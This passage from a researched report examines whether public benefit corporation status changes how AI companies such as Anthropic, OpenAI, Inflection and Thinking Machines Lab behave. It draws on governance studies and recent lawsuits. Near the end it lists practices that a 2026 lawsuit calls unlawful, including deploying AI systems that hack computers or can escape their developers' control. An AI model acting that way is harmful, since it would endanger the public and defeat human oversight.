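Each founder share has 100 votes and each ordinary share has one, so the founders need only 1% of the stock for a majority. If Thinking Machines Lab is a Delaware company, Murati's board vote and the founders' shares are enough to keep or drop its PBC status, whatever the investors think. The public benefit therefore depends on Murati's commitment to it.

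A venture capitalist told Fortune that this kind of control "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors no longer have a real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. The objection is stronger for a PBC, because the law makes the board responsible for the balancing and here one director decides the result. Murati's control could also cause trouble in court if a buyer offered her a job, as Microsoft did Suleyman, because she might no longer count as a disinterested director.

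*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati argued in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months, that AI has too few structural checks. Her own company reportedly has no check on her, though she may have meant outside checks, such as regulation. She also saw OpenAI's board dismiss Altman in 2023, which could make a founder think about who can remove them.

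### The founders who left

Control of the votes has not kept the team together. Tulloch left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that Zoph and Metz were returning. Weng followed them to OpenAI in July after months of severe illness, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*. At least four of the five co-founders Murati recruited have therefore left, along with about a third of the team, as Стаценко (2026) noted in November in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

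The company's legal form is not to blame for the departures. Tulloch stayed only about a year at Meta, a far richer and ordinary corporation, as Albergotti (2026) reported in September in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Researchers with this many job options move often. If the departed founders kept their shares, they may also have kept some votes in a company that now competes with their employer. Some companies convert such shares into ordinary ones when a founder leaves, but Thinking Machines Lab's terms are not public.

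The departures have not deterred investors. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported that the company wanted at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. Dina's (2026) *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* summarises later reporting in The Information that put the sum at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. The company was still preparing the round in early November, and its valuation had more than tripled in a year.

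Inflection also lost its team, but nearly all at once, to a single buyer, after its founder decided to leave. Murati stayed at Thinking Machines Lab, which still had a product and willing investors. Her company may come to resemble Inflection more if Nvidia does supply half the money, because it would then depend heavily on one large technology company, as Inflection did on Microsoft.

### Safe Superintelligence

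Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. A safe superintelligence is its only goal and planned product. The founders said their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. Suleyman wanted a legal purpose to do roughly the same. The founders did not say that the company was a PBC or mention a trust or special share, and its legal form remains undocumented.

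Sutskever had reason to doubt such devices, because he was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman and had seen a nonprofit with full legal control give way within days.

In 2025, CNBC reported that Meta had tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, then turned to hiring the startup's chief executive, Gross. He left that summer, and Sutskever took over. The company stayed independent because its leaders did not want to sell, though no charter required them to refuse. Being a PBC would not have prevented Gross from leaving.

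### The benefit corporations side by side

This table covers the AI developers in this story whose benefit status is documented.

| Company | State and form | Stated benefit | Extra control device | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Delaware PBC | Human well-being and productivity | None announced | Apparently still a PBC; sells AI to businesses |
| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024 or earlier | A positive impact on society and the environment | None reported | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation |
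| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC; state not reported | AI that extends human will and judgment (its public mission) | Deciding board vote for Murati; founders' shares with 100 times the votes, as reported | Private, raising money |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware PBC | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Nonprofit appoints the board; mission alone counts on safety | Private, with a confidential filing to list |
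| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good | Trust elects a majority of the board; founders' special share | Listed on Nasdaq |

A start-up can adopt public benefit status almost for free. Its founders add a heading and a sentence or two to a charter they have to file anyway, usually when they own nearly all the shares. In Delaware, the main continuing burden is a private report every two years.

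A company can also drop public benefit status easily unless someone with a vote objects. At OpenAI, the Foundation can veto a change of mission, and at Anthropic, a board majority chosen by the trust could refuse to propose one. xAI had no comparable safeguard. Inflection had none either, but its shareholders had nothing to gain by dropping the status.

### Why some founders do without it

A founder who shares Suleyman's aims can reasonably choose an ordinary corporation, whose directors already have considerable freedom to spend on safety. Delaware law does not require a controlling shareholder to sell, so a founder with most of the votes can turn down a careless buyer even if the company is not a PBC.

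This reasoning has limits, since craigslist's founders controlled their company and still lost to eBay in court. PBC status would have given them a much better defence. So the status is useful to a founder who plans to say publicly that safety comes before profit, even one with a majority of the votes.

The status also has drawbacks that grow with the company. Critics can compare the annual report that Nevada requires with the company's conduct, and in either state the duty gives some shareholders another ground to sue. A founder who expects to merge with a larger group may see no point in a status that will probably end with the merger. One who adopts it and later drops it risks the headlines that xAI eventually got.

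## Is there evidence that benefit status changes what AI companies do?

There is some evidence that benefit status changes who invests in a company, but very little that it changes what the company then does. The effect on conduct is hard to measure, partly because founders choose the status themselves, and a founder who cares enough about safety to set up a public benefit corporation might have made the same decisions in an ordinary one. Only a handful of leading AI developers have ever had the status, so outsiders have few cases in which to separate its effect from that of the founders who chose it.

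### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The study compares three companies' legal structures with their conduct. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. OpenAI went from nonprofit to capped-profit company to PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust. All three describe their missions in similar words, as building AI that benefits humanity.

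Lévesque concludes that a company's structure doesn't determine what it does when money and mission conflict. In her view, even AI companies with very different structures all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company in that position has to keep its investors willing to fund it, whatever its charter says. In the study's abstract, which appeared two weeks earlier, Lévesque (2026, *Coming Soon*) adds that stock market listings increase this pressure.

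A comparison of three companies can show that PBC status does not guarantee a company will serve its mission, because one clear case of a PBC putting money first is enough. Lévesque's argument on this point is well supported, since the statute includes no such guarantee.

It is much harder to show with three companies that structure makes no difference at all. Google pays for its AI out of a very profitable advertising business, OpenAI has by far the most popular chatbot, and people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Any of these differences could hide an effect of legal form, or look like one. OpenAI can be compared before and after its changes of structure, but its revenue, its competitors and most of its board changed in the same years. Companies that are broadly similar, for example in raising as much money as possible, can also differ in smaller decisions, like the two releases that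 OpenAI's safety committee asked the company to delay.

Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favor of money is the easiest part of the argument to refute, because a single counterexample would disprove it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be one.

### Investors outside AI

Researchers have much larger samples in other industries. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) links the more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024 to records of venture capital deals. Of the PBC start-ups formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other Delaware start-ups.

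This is good evidence against the fear that investors will avoid a company with a public purpose. But the doubling overstates the effect of the status, because it includes companies that started as ordinary corporations and converted later. Among companies that both converted and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first investment or afterwards, so for most of them the status cannot have attracted the first investor. When Chen and Mezzanotti leave out the converts and account for the year of formation, the gap shrinks to 2.9 percentage points, which makes a PBC about one and a half times as likely as a typical start-up to get funding.

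The remaining gap seems to come largely from investors who want their money to do some good. After a venture capital firm raised a fund with stated social aims, it was 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year. More than 20 states have limited how their public pension funds, which supply a lot of venture capital, can consider such aims. After a state did this, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. Chen and Mezzanotti conclude that the form mainly helps founders and investors with similar aims find each other.

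How far this carries over to AI is doubtful. The biggest backers of OpenAI and Anthropic include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which are not impact funds and have commercial reasons to invest. An earlier study of PBC start-ups, *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), fits these investors better. It argues that PBC status may be a secondary factor when venture capitalists decide what to fund.

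Investors in PBCs did not do badly. Their deals were at least as likely as comparable non-PBC deals to end in a stock market listing, and none of the venture-backed PBCs that listed changed back into an ordinary corporation before or around then. Anthropic followed this pattern when it kept its PBC status for its listing in November 2026.

Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs are more likely than other companies to file green patents, though no more likely to file patents in general. This is their only result on what PBCs do with the money. It is consistent with a real difference in behavior, but founders who wanted to work on green technology may have preferred to set up PBCs. Chen and Mezzanotti leave open whether PBCs deliver on their promises.

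### How seriously do PBCs commit themselves?

A company that wanted to be held to its purpose could write stronger terms into its charter than Delaware requires. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, checked whether companies do. He compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions, with those of 340 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size and age.

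| Commitment | PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A larger vote than the law requires to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Classes of shares with different votes | 9 |
| At least one of the two above | 11 |
| B Lab certification, for the company or a subsidiary | 12 |
| At least one of all three | 16 |

Of the 15 companies that did not protect their PBC status with a larger vote, 13 required one to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to make a clause hard to remove.

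None of the 19 charters made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission, and PBCs restricted shareholder lawsuits about as much as ordinary corporations did. The PBCs' boards and their ratings on environmental and social conduct were also essentially the same as those of ordinary corporations.

Dammann is less pessimistic than these results might suggest. He points out that 16 of the 19 used some device to show commitment. He also finds that companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs wrote stronger charters, which he takes to mean that the weak ones partly reflect inexperience. That is plausible, but one of the devices, multiple classes of shares, is weak evidence of commitment, since Google's parent has them without being a PBC.

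### Do they report, and do they last?

Early compliance with reporting requirements was poor. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray searched in July 2014 for reports from 100 active benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These states require companies to publish the report online or, if they have no website, to give it to anyone who asks. Murray had expected 30% to 60% to comply, but only eight had a report. Excluding the 22 that had no website and never answered his messages, the rate was about 10%.

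Most of these companies were small and new, and some managers did not seem to know the rules, so the figure is weak evidence about a company with Anthropic's legal department. It does show what happened when nobody enforced the duty. Researchers cannot easily repeat the study in Delaware, where a PBC may keep its report private.

Anthropic publishes its public benefit report, which is more than the law requires. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) thinks the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results. He contrasts them with its prospectus, about 30% of which covers risks. The prospectus treats risks such as catastrophes and lost jobs as possible costs to Anthropic, while he wants an account of the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti keeps a register of harms from AI and has an interest in the comparison. Still, the statute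 requires facts about the company's success in meeting its objectives, which an account of effort alone would not provide.

Another question is whether a public purpose makes a company more likely to fail. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed companies formed in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18 of 99 benefit corporations (18%) were still active, against 34 of 138 randomly chosen ordinary corporations (25%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the samples are small. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anything from about 17 percentage points worse for the benefit corporations to 4 points better, so the study rules out a large survival advantage but not a large disadvantage.

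Research on how companies perform after committing to a purpose deals mostly with certified B Corps rather than PBCs. *Signaling Authentic Corporate Social Responsibility and Financial Performance* (Arikan and Tosun, 2023) compared British companies between 2006 and 2019 and found that private companies became less profitable after certification than similar companies without it. Another study that Staples and Sharma review also found a drop, but it faded with time. Lower profits could mean that the companies were spending money on their purpose or that certification distracted them, and the profit figures cannot show which.

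### Anthropic's first Claude

In AI, the useful cases are those where a company gave up money or declined to. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, since ChatGPT was still far ahead of other chatbots a year later.

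Anthropic was already a PBC, but its directors hardly needed that legal protection to justify the delay, since the board of an ordinary start-up could have defended it as caution about an untested product. Anthropic's trust did not yet exist, so it can't explain the delay either.

The comparison with OpenAI also counts against a legal explanation. OpenAI, then under nonprofit control, had a much stronger legal commitment to its mission than Anthropic, yet it released its chatbot first. OpenAI could argue that early release served the mission by letting society get used to the technology, but in that case the people in charge were deciding what the mission required.

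The founders' views fit the facts better than benefit status does. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it held Claude back until the gap with what other companies had released was smaller, though nothing in its charter set that timing.

### The Pentagon and the weapons pledges

In 2026 the US defense department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Ramos writes in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that this came after the company insisted on safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Such a label can cost a supplier more than the disputed contract, since other defense contractors may avoid its products.

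Anthropic therefore accepted a serious commercial risk to keep to a limit it thought right, which is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's conclusion. She could reply that the refusal was also good for business, because it set Anthropic apart from its competitors and may have pleased its staff and customers. The company later earned the $33.2 billion in nine months and listed in November. But nobody could be sure of that when the dispute began, and a company interested only in money would probably have looked for a compromise.

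The founders' convictions are again a more likely explanation for Anthropic's stance toward the Pentagon than its PBC status. Anthropic's charter calls for the "responsible development" of AI but does not mention weapons or surveillance. A director could have cited the same words to support the Pentagon, arguing that a responsible developer should help a democratic government defend itself. The trust also did not yet elect a majority of the board when the dispute began. The charter would still have been a useful defense if an investor had objected.

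*Developments in the Law*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey, points out that benefit mandates respond to threats from shareholders. Here the main pressure came from the government, which was also a customer.

Anthropic can be compared with Google, an ordinary corporation. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those pledges in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

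The companies' choices about military work match their leaders' opinions but not their legal forms. Anthropic, a PBC, kept its limits, and Google, an ordinary corporation, dropped its own. But Google's ordinary charter had not stopped it from pledging those limits or from keeping the pledge for more than six years. Neither company had put its limits in its charter, so Anthropic's management could drop them as Google did. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, while a nonprofit still controlled the company, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons.

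OpenAI's move into advertising is a better example for Lévesque. OpenAI announced personalized ads in January 2026, three months after it became a PBC. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), it had insisted for the previous two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. OpenAI's mission-only rule covers safety and security, and its directors are unlikely to have counted ads as either. OpenAI had an obvious reason to sell ads, since it has very high costs and hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. The balancing duty did not prevent the decision or require the board to explain it to the public.

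### Why safety ratings don't settle it

Comparing the safety ratings of PBCs with those of other AI companies is a poor way to test whether benefit status changes what companies do. If a rating gives credit for legal structure, the comparison is partly circular. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, includes company structure among the indicators it uses to assess developers. Its entry for OpenAI covered the cap on profits, the Charter's promise to stop competing, and the December 2024 restructuring plan.

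Other ratings are based on companies' written policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI scored 0% for having governing bodies outside its board that oversee decisions, because its safety framework mentions none, and 20% for safety culture. The scores appeared in December 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee already had the power to stop the PBC's releases. Such a rating can therefore miss a safeguard that exists on paper elsewhere, and presumably a company could score highly for a well-written policy that it ignores.

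Even perfect ratings would not separate the effect of benefit status from the effect of the founders. Anthropic's founders started the company because they worried about safety, and the same worries led them to adopt the PBC form, set up the trust and fund safety research. A high rating for Anthropic would reflect all of these. A low rating for xAI would not help much either, because the same founder adopted the status and gave it up. With so few companies, one unusual founder can determine whether a pattern appears at all.

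### The case for an effect

PBC status should matter most for decisions that an ordinary board could not defend as good for shareholders, such as permanently shelving a company's best model because it is too dangerous. No AI company is known to have made such a decision, so the lack of a visible effect so far is weaker evidence that the status has no effect than it seems. Legal protection also matters more at listed companies, where shareholders can sue more easily, and Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026.

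There is some evidence from outside AI that directors' duties influence what companies do. Nevada's Senate Bill 203 weakened shareholder primacy, the principle that directors should put shareholders first. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, compared the affected companies with others and found that their governance got worse, their value fell, and they made more acquisitions but worse ones. Managers got more freedom, and nothing in these results suggests that the public gained from it. PBCs differ in that their investors know about the wider duty when they buy in, but giving managers more freedom from shareholders does not necessarily make them pursue a mission.

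PBC status may also help with recruitment. Dammann notes that job applicants often care whether an employer has an ethical mission as well as a financial one, and Staples and Sharma cite research that links a social mission with more engaged staff and lower turnover. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a few hundred researchers can choose among many employers. Hiring people who care about the mission also makes it harder for a lab to abandon it, since they may object or leave. But these studies concern the mission, which a company can have without being a PBC, as DeepMind did. Inflection and Thinking Machines Lab both had PBC status and still lost much of their founding talent.

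*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a history of the leading labs, claims that the PBC structure turned safety at Anthropic into an obligation rather than a marketing narrative. This overstates what the balancing duty requires. It also argues that Anthropic became vulnerable when Amazon invested, because investors' expectations of a return will increasingly compete with the mission.

Dario Amodei makes a narrower case for Anthropic's structure. He told TIME that the 2023 crisis at OpenAI had convinced him that the structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances make such a breakdown much harder. But he was defending the trust and the rest of the arrangement, which go well beyond PBC status. His argument is also about stability, which can preserve a bad policy as well as a good one.

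### The case against

The simplest argument against an effect is that, under the law, benefit status could change the outcome of only a narrow range of decisions, and none of the decisions about Claude, weapons or advertising clearly falls within that range. In each case, someone could have used the same charter to defend the opposite choice.

Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, argues that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed how hard it is even for well-meaning founders to bind a company to an enforceable purpose. The case was later dismissed because Musk had sued too late, which supports Tallarita's argument. He warns governments that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

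Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that society must not let private technology companies alone control the roll-out of AI.

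## What would make a public benefit purpose harder to abandon?

A company can bind itself to its purpose more tightly than Delaware's statute requires. It can limit investors' returns, give outsiders a vote or a right to sue, or at least publish its terms. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection is a hard test of these measures, because none of the rules that applied to Inflection hindered the deal.

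### Asset locks

Since 2005 Britain has had the community interest company (CIC), whose owners cannot drop its purpose. A CIC must benefit a community, which can be the residents of one town or the whole population. An asset lock keeps its property and profits in use for that community. The company can sell assets to anyone at full market value, but it can give them away only to a charity or similar body, or for the community's benefit.

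The British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* also limits what investors can earn. Private shareholders can receive at most 35% of the profits as dividends. If the company buys back their shares or closes, they get no more than the shares originally cost, plus any unpaid dividend. A community interest company can dissolve or become a charity, but it cannot become an ordinary company.

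A public official, the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, decides whether a company qualifies and can act if it stops serving its community. The *Information Pack* (2026) from the regulator's office describes a "light touch" approach without proactive supervision of individual companies, so the regulator depends on people, who need not be shareholders, to report problems. Complaints that a company has breached its asset lock are among those that may lead to a formal investigation. Delaware offers the public no similar way to complain.

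### Ownership by a foundation

In Denmark, foundations control many large companies. The best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and weight-loss drugs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds scientific and humanitarian work, owns all of the company's A shares through a holding company, Novo Holdings. Each A share has ten votes, and each B share, the kind the public can buy, has one. The A shares make up about 24% of the capital and 76% of the votes, by the share counts in Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, and reports that it has 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes in total.

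Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, OpenAI's foundation controls a company with a minority of its equity, but the board of OpenAI's foundation may give up that control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid the sale of its A shares for as long as the foundation exists, and require its board to block any share issue that would cost it the majority in the holding company. The Danish Business Authority checks that foundations of this kind follow their articles.

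The Copenhagen economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, notes that earlier studies found them as profitable on average as investor-owned companies. Selection may explain some of this, since a founder is more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one. Low borrowing also suits AI developers poorly, because they commit to very large computing bills years ahead. Tax law has made such foundations rare in the United States since 1969.

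### Vetoes and published terms

A special voting share can carry a veto as well as the right to choose directors. OpenAI's Class N stock, for example, lets the OpenAI Foundation block a sale of the company or its material assets. But Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence from Inflection, which is not obviously a sale, so a veto would cover that kind of deal more clearly if it named licences. The charter of Stream TV, the company in the Delaware case on asset sales, came closer to doing this by giving one class of shareholders a vote on disposing of its intellectual property.

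A veto could be limited to licences where the licensee also hires a large part of the staff. A veto over every licence would be unworkable, because AI companies make their money by licensing models.

Outsiders can't judge any of these protections without reading them. Anthropic's trust had existed for three years before the company's listing documents showed who could overrule it. An article in ProMarket, an online magazine at the University of Chicago, argues that a well-intentioned AI lab should be as open as a listed company, even while private, by publishing its charter, ownership, executive pay, major contracts and dealings with related parties. The article calls this far better than secrecy but not a perfect substitute for legal enforcement.

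### Giving outsiders the power to enforce

ProMarket also says that a lab's commitment to a social mission is credible only if outsiders have real power to enforce it and strong incentives to do so. Nevada already lets a benefit corporation's charter name people who may sue, so a founder there could name an employees' group or a safety charity.

A right to sue is of little use if the purpose is vague. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls on public benefit corporations to set specific, measurable goals with deadlines, and on state lawmakers to strengthen the corporate form. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* called for OpenAI's charter to define what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone.

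A state attorney general can act for the public without owning shares, as California's can under its 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. ProMarket objects that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Before OpenAI's restructuring, Tech Policy Press raised a different concern, that officials might end up supervising a nonprofit with no power to carry out their decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors partly addresses this concern, if the Foundation uses it.

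Lévesque doubts that corporate structure restrains AI companies, and her study for the AI Now Institute ends with tools that advocates and civil society groups could use instead. She thinks stock market listings add to the financial pressure but also create new opportunities for shareholder activism and bring stricter duties under securities law. A listed company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits from them and action by the SEC. So a company that tells investors it will hold back dangerous models takes a legal risk if it releases them.

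Judges often dismiss such claims when the statement was only a vague aspiration, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Activism is limited at Anthropic because the founders can defeat any shareholder proposal, though a large protest vote might still embarrass them.

### Would any of this have stopped Microsoft?

Microsoft would not make job offers until Inflection and its shareholders had waived their claims over the recruitment, so anyone with the power to withhold the waiver or the licence could have blocked the deal in the form it took. In this table, "stopped" refers to the contracts, because nobody could have stopped the staff from resigning.

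| Device | Likely effect on the deal | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asset lock | Neither stopped nor delayed, but investors would have earned less | The lock permits sales at market value |
| Foundation with most of the votes | Could have stopped it | It could refuse the waiver and replace the directors |
| Special share with a veto over sales and licences | Could have stopped it | Microsoft wanted the licence |
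| Published agreements | Disclosed it | Publication gives nobody a vote |
| Right to sue for outsiders | Delayed it at most, and only with advance notice | Outsiders heard about the deal when Microsoft announced it |
| Agreement with an attorney general | Delayed it, if the notice clause covered licences | Officials would have had time to go to court |
| Securities law and shareholder activism | Disclosed it | Inflection was private, but Microsoft had to report to its own investors |

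An asset lock at Inflection would have mattered mostly to the investors. They reportedly got back more than they had put in, whereas a community interest company buying back their shares could have returned only what they paid. Dividends would hardly have made up the difference, because Inflection had been losing money. Anything left over would have had to be used for the company's purpose. Most investors would probably still have agreed to the deal, because getting their money back from a company without a business model is attractive. The lock also wouldn't have affected Suleyman's new salary and Microsoft stock, which never passed through Inflection.

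A foundation would have had the most bargaining power. With no profit target of its own, it could have refused the waiver until Microsoft agreed to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety. But it would have known that refusing might leave it in control of a company whose founder wanted to go. OpenAI's nonprofit board had faced the same problem four months earlier and had given in, despite having full legal control. The holder of a veto share would have had even less bargaining power, since it could block the contracts but could not appoint a new board to run the remaining company.

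If the foundation had refused, Microsoft could still have recruited people a few at a time, without Inflection's code and models. That would have been slower and more expensive, and some of the team might have stayed. But engineers take their general skills with them, which were a large part of what Microsoft was paying for.

The usefulness of the remaining devices would have depended on timing. Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March, and Microsoft announced the hiring 18 days later, on 19 March. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice of a change of control, which is longer than that gap. But the same clause would not have covered the Inflection deal, because Microsoft never formally took control. No attorney general had a reason to negotiate such a clause with Inflection anyway, since it had never been a charity.

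Without similar notice, an outsider with a right to sue would have been too late, because no judge could have ordered the engineers back to Inflection. With notice, a plaintiff might have delayed the deal by a few weeks by pointing to the directors' ties to Microsoft, but would then have had to show that the deal harmed "human well-being and productivity".

Microsoft, the other party to the deal, told its investors about Reid Hoffman's stakes in Inflection, and competition authorities later published much of the remaining detail. ProMarket's rules would have made public the price and the terms of the waiver, reports of which still rely on unnamed sources.

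These safeguards mostly protect against pressure from investors, but Inflection lost its independence through the actions of a partner and its own staff. The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* argues that the missions of private, closely held companies like Inflection have received too little attention.

### What stronger protection costs

Legal limits that protect a company's purpose can make it harder to raise capital. Lawfare makes this point about nonprofits, which cannot take equity investors. A community interest company can, but investors seem unlikely to put $1.3 billion into a chatbot company that could pay out only 35% of its profits.

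Judging by Anthropic's listing, restricting investors' votes seems to cost a company much less than restricting their returns. But Anthropic is an unusually attractive investment, and a start-up with no revenue may not be able to impose the same voting limits.

Rules that protect a company from its investors also protect whoever controls it. In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to remake the drug company's board and make its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the company too. Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that Norway's central bank investment fund abstained and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against. This did not change the result. The foundation may well have been right about what the company needed, but the other owners had no way to correct it if it was wrong.

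IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* adds that foundation board members don't share in the profits, which can weaken their motivation to run the business well, and that official supervision varies between countries. The alternative is to let investors overrule the people responsible for protecting the mission. According to the trade publication Governance Intelligence, a paper comparing OpenAI and Anthropic found that this power protects investors from severe harm but may make those people less effective on safety.

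Making a company's legal form or purpose permanent can also preserve a mistake. If OpenAI's founders had made its nonprofit form permanent, it would probably have become a minor laboratory, because donations could not pay for its research. If Inflection's purpose had been permanent, the company would have been bound to a promise of productivity that never mentioned safety.

A charter can avoid some of the problems with forbidding changes to the company's purpose by requiring an independent body's consent instead, as OpenAI's does. The result then depends on how good that body is.

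### Rules from outside

Some critics think that strengthening charters is misdirected effort, and that governments and courts should regulate what AI developers do, whatever their charters contain. The Inflection deal is good evidence for this view. When Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, its charter no longer covered their work. A law requiring safety tests would still have applied to them, so it would have mattered much less which company employed them.

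On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names two public benefit corporations and the OpenAI Foundation alongside ordinary companies, and accuses them all of violating the same statute.

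That statute is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
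- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. They don't need to own shares to sue, but private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. That is probably why they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

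Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's amended registration statement, filed two days earlier, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This gives some support to Lévesque's point about securities law, since Anthropic made that admission in a document written for investors and its opponents used it within days.

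The suit will be hard to win in full. The plaintiffs have a stronger case on hacking, which is already illegal, than in arguing that it is unlawful to develop a technology Congress has chosen not to regulate. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole industry over future harm.

State governments have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to bar new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. These lawsuits do not depend on OpenAI's history as a charity, so the states could bring similar cases against any developer.

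Competition law can also penalise caution. An antitrust suit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of harming paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to slow down AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A public benefit charter helps to protect directors if shareholders object to their company slowing down on its own, but it does not exempt companies from competition law if they agree to slow down together.
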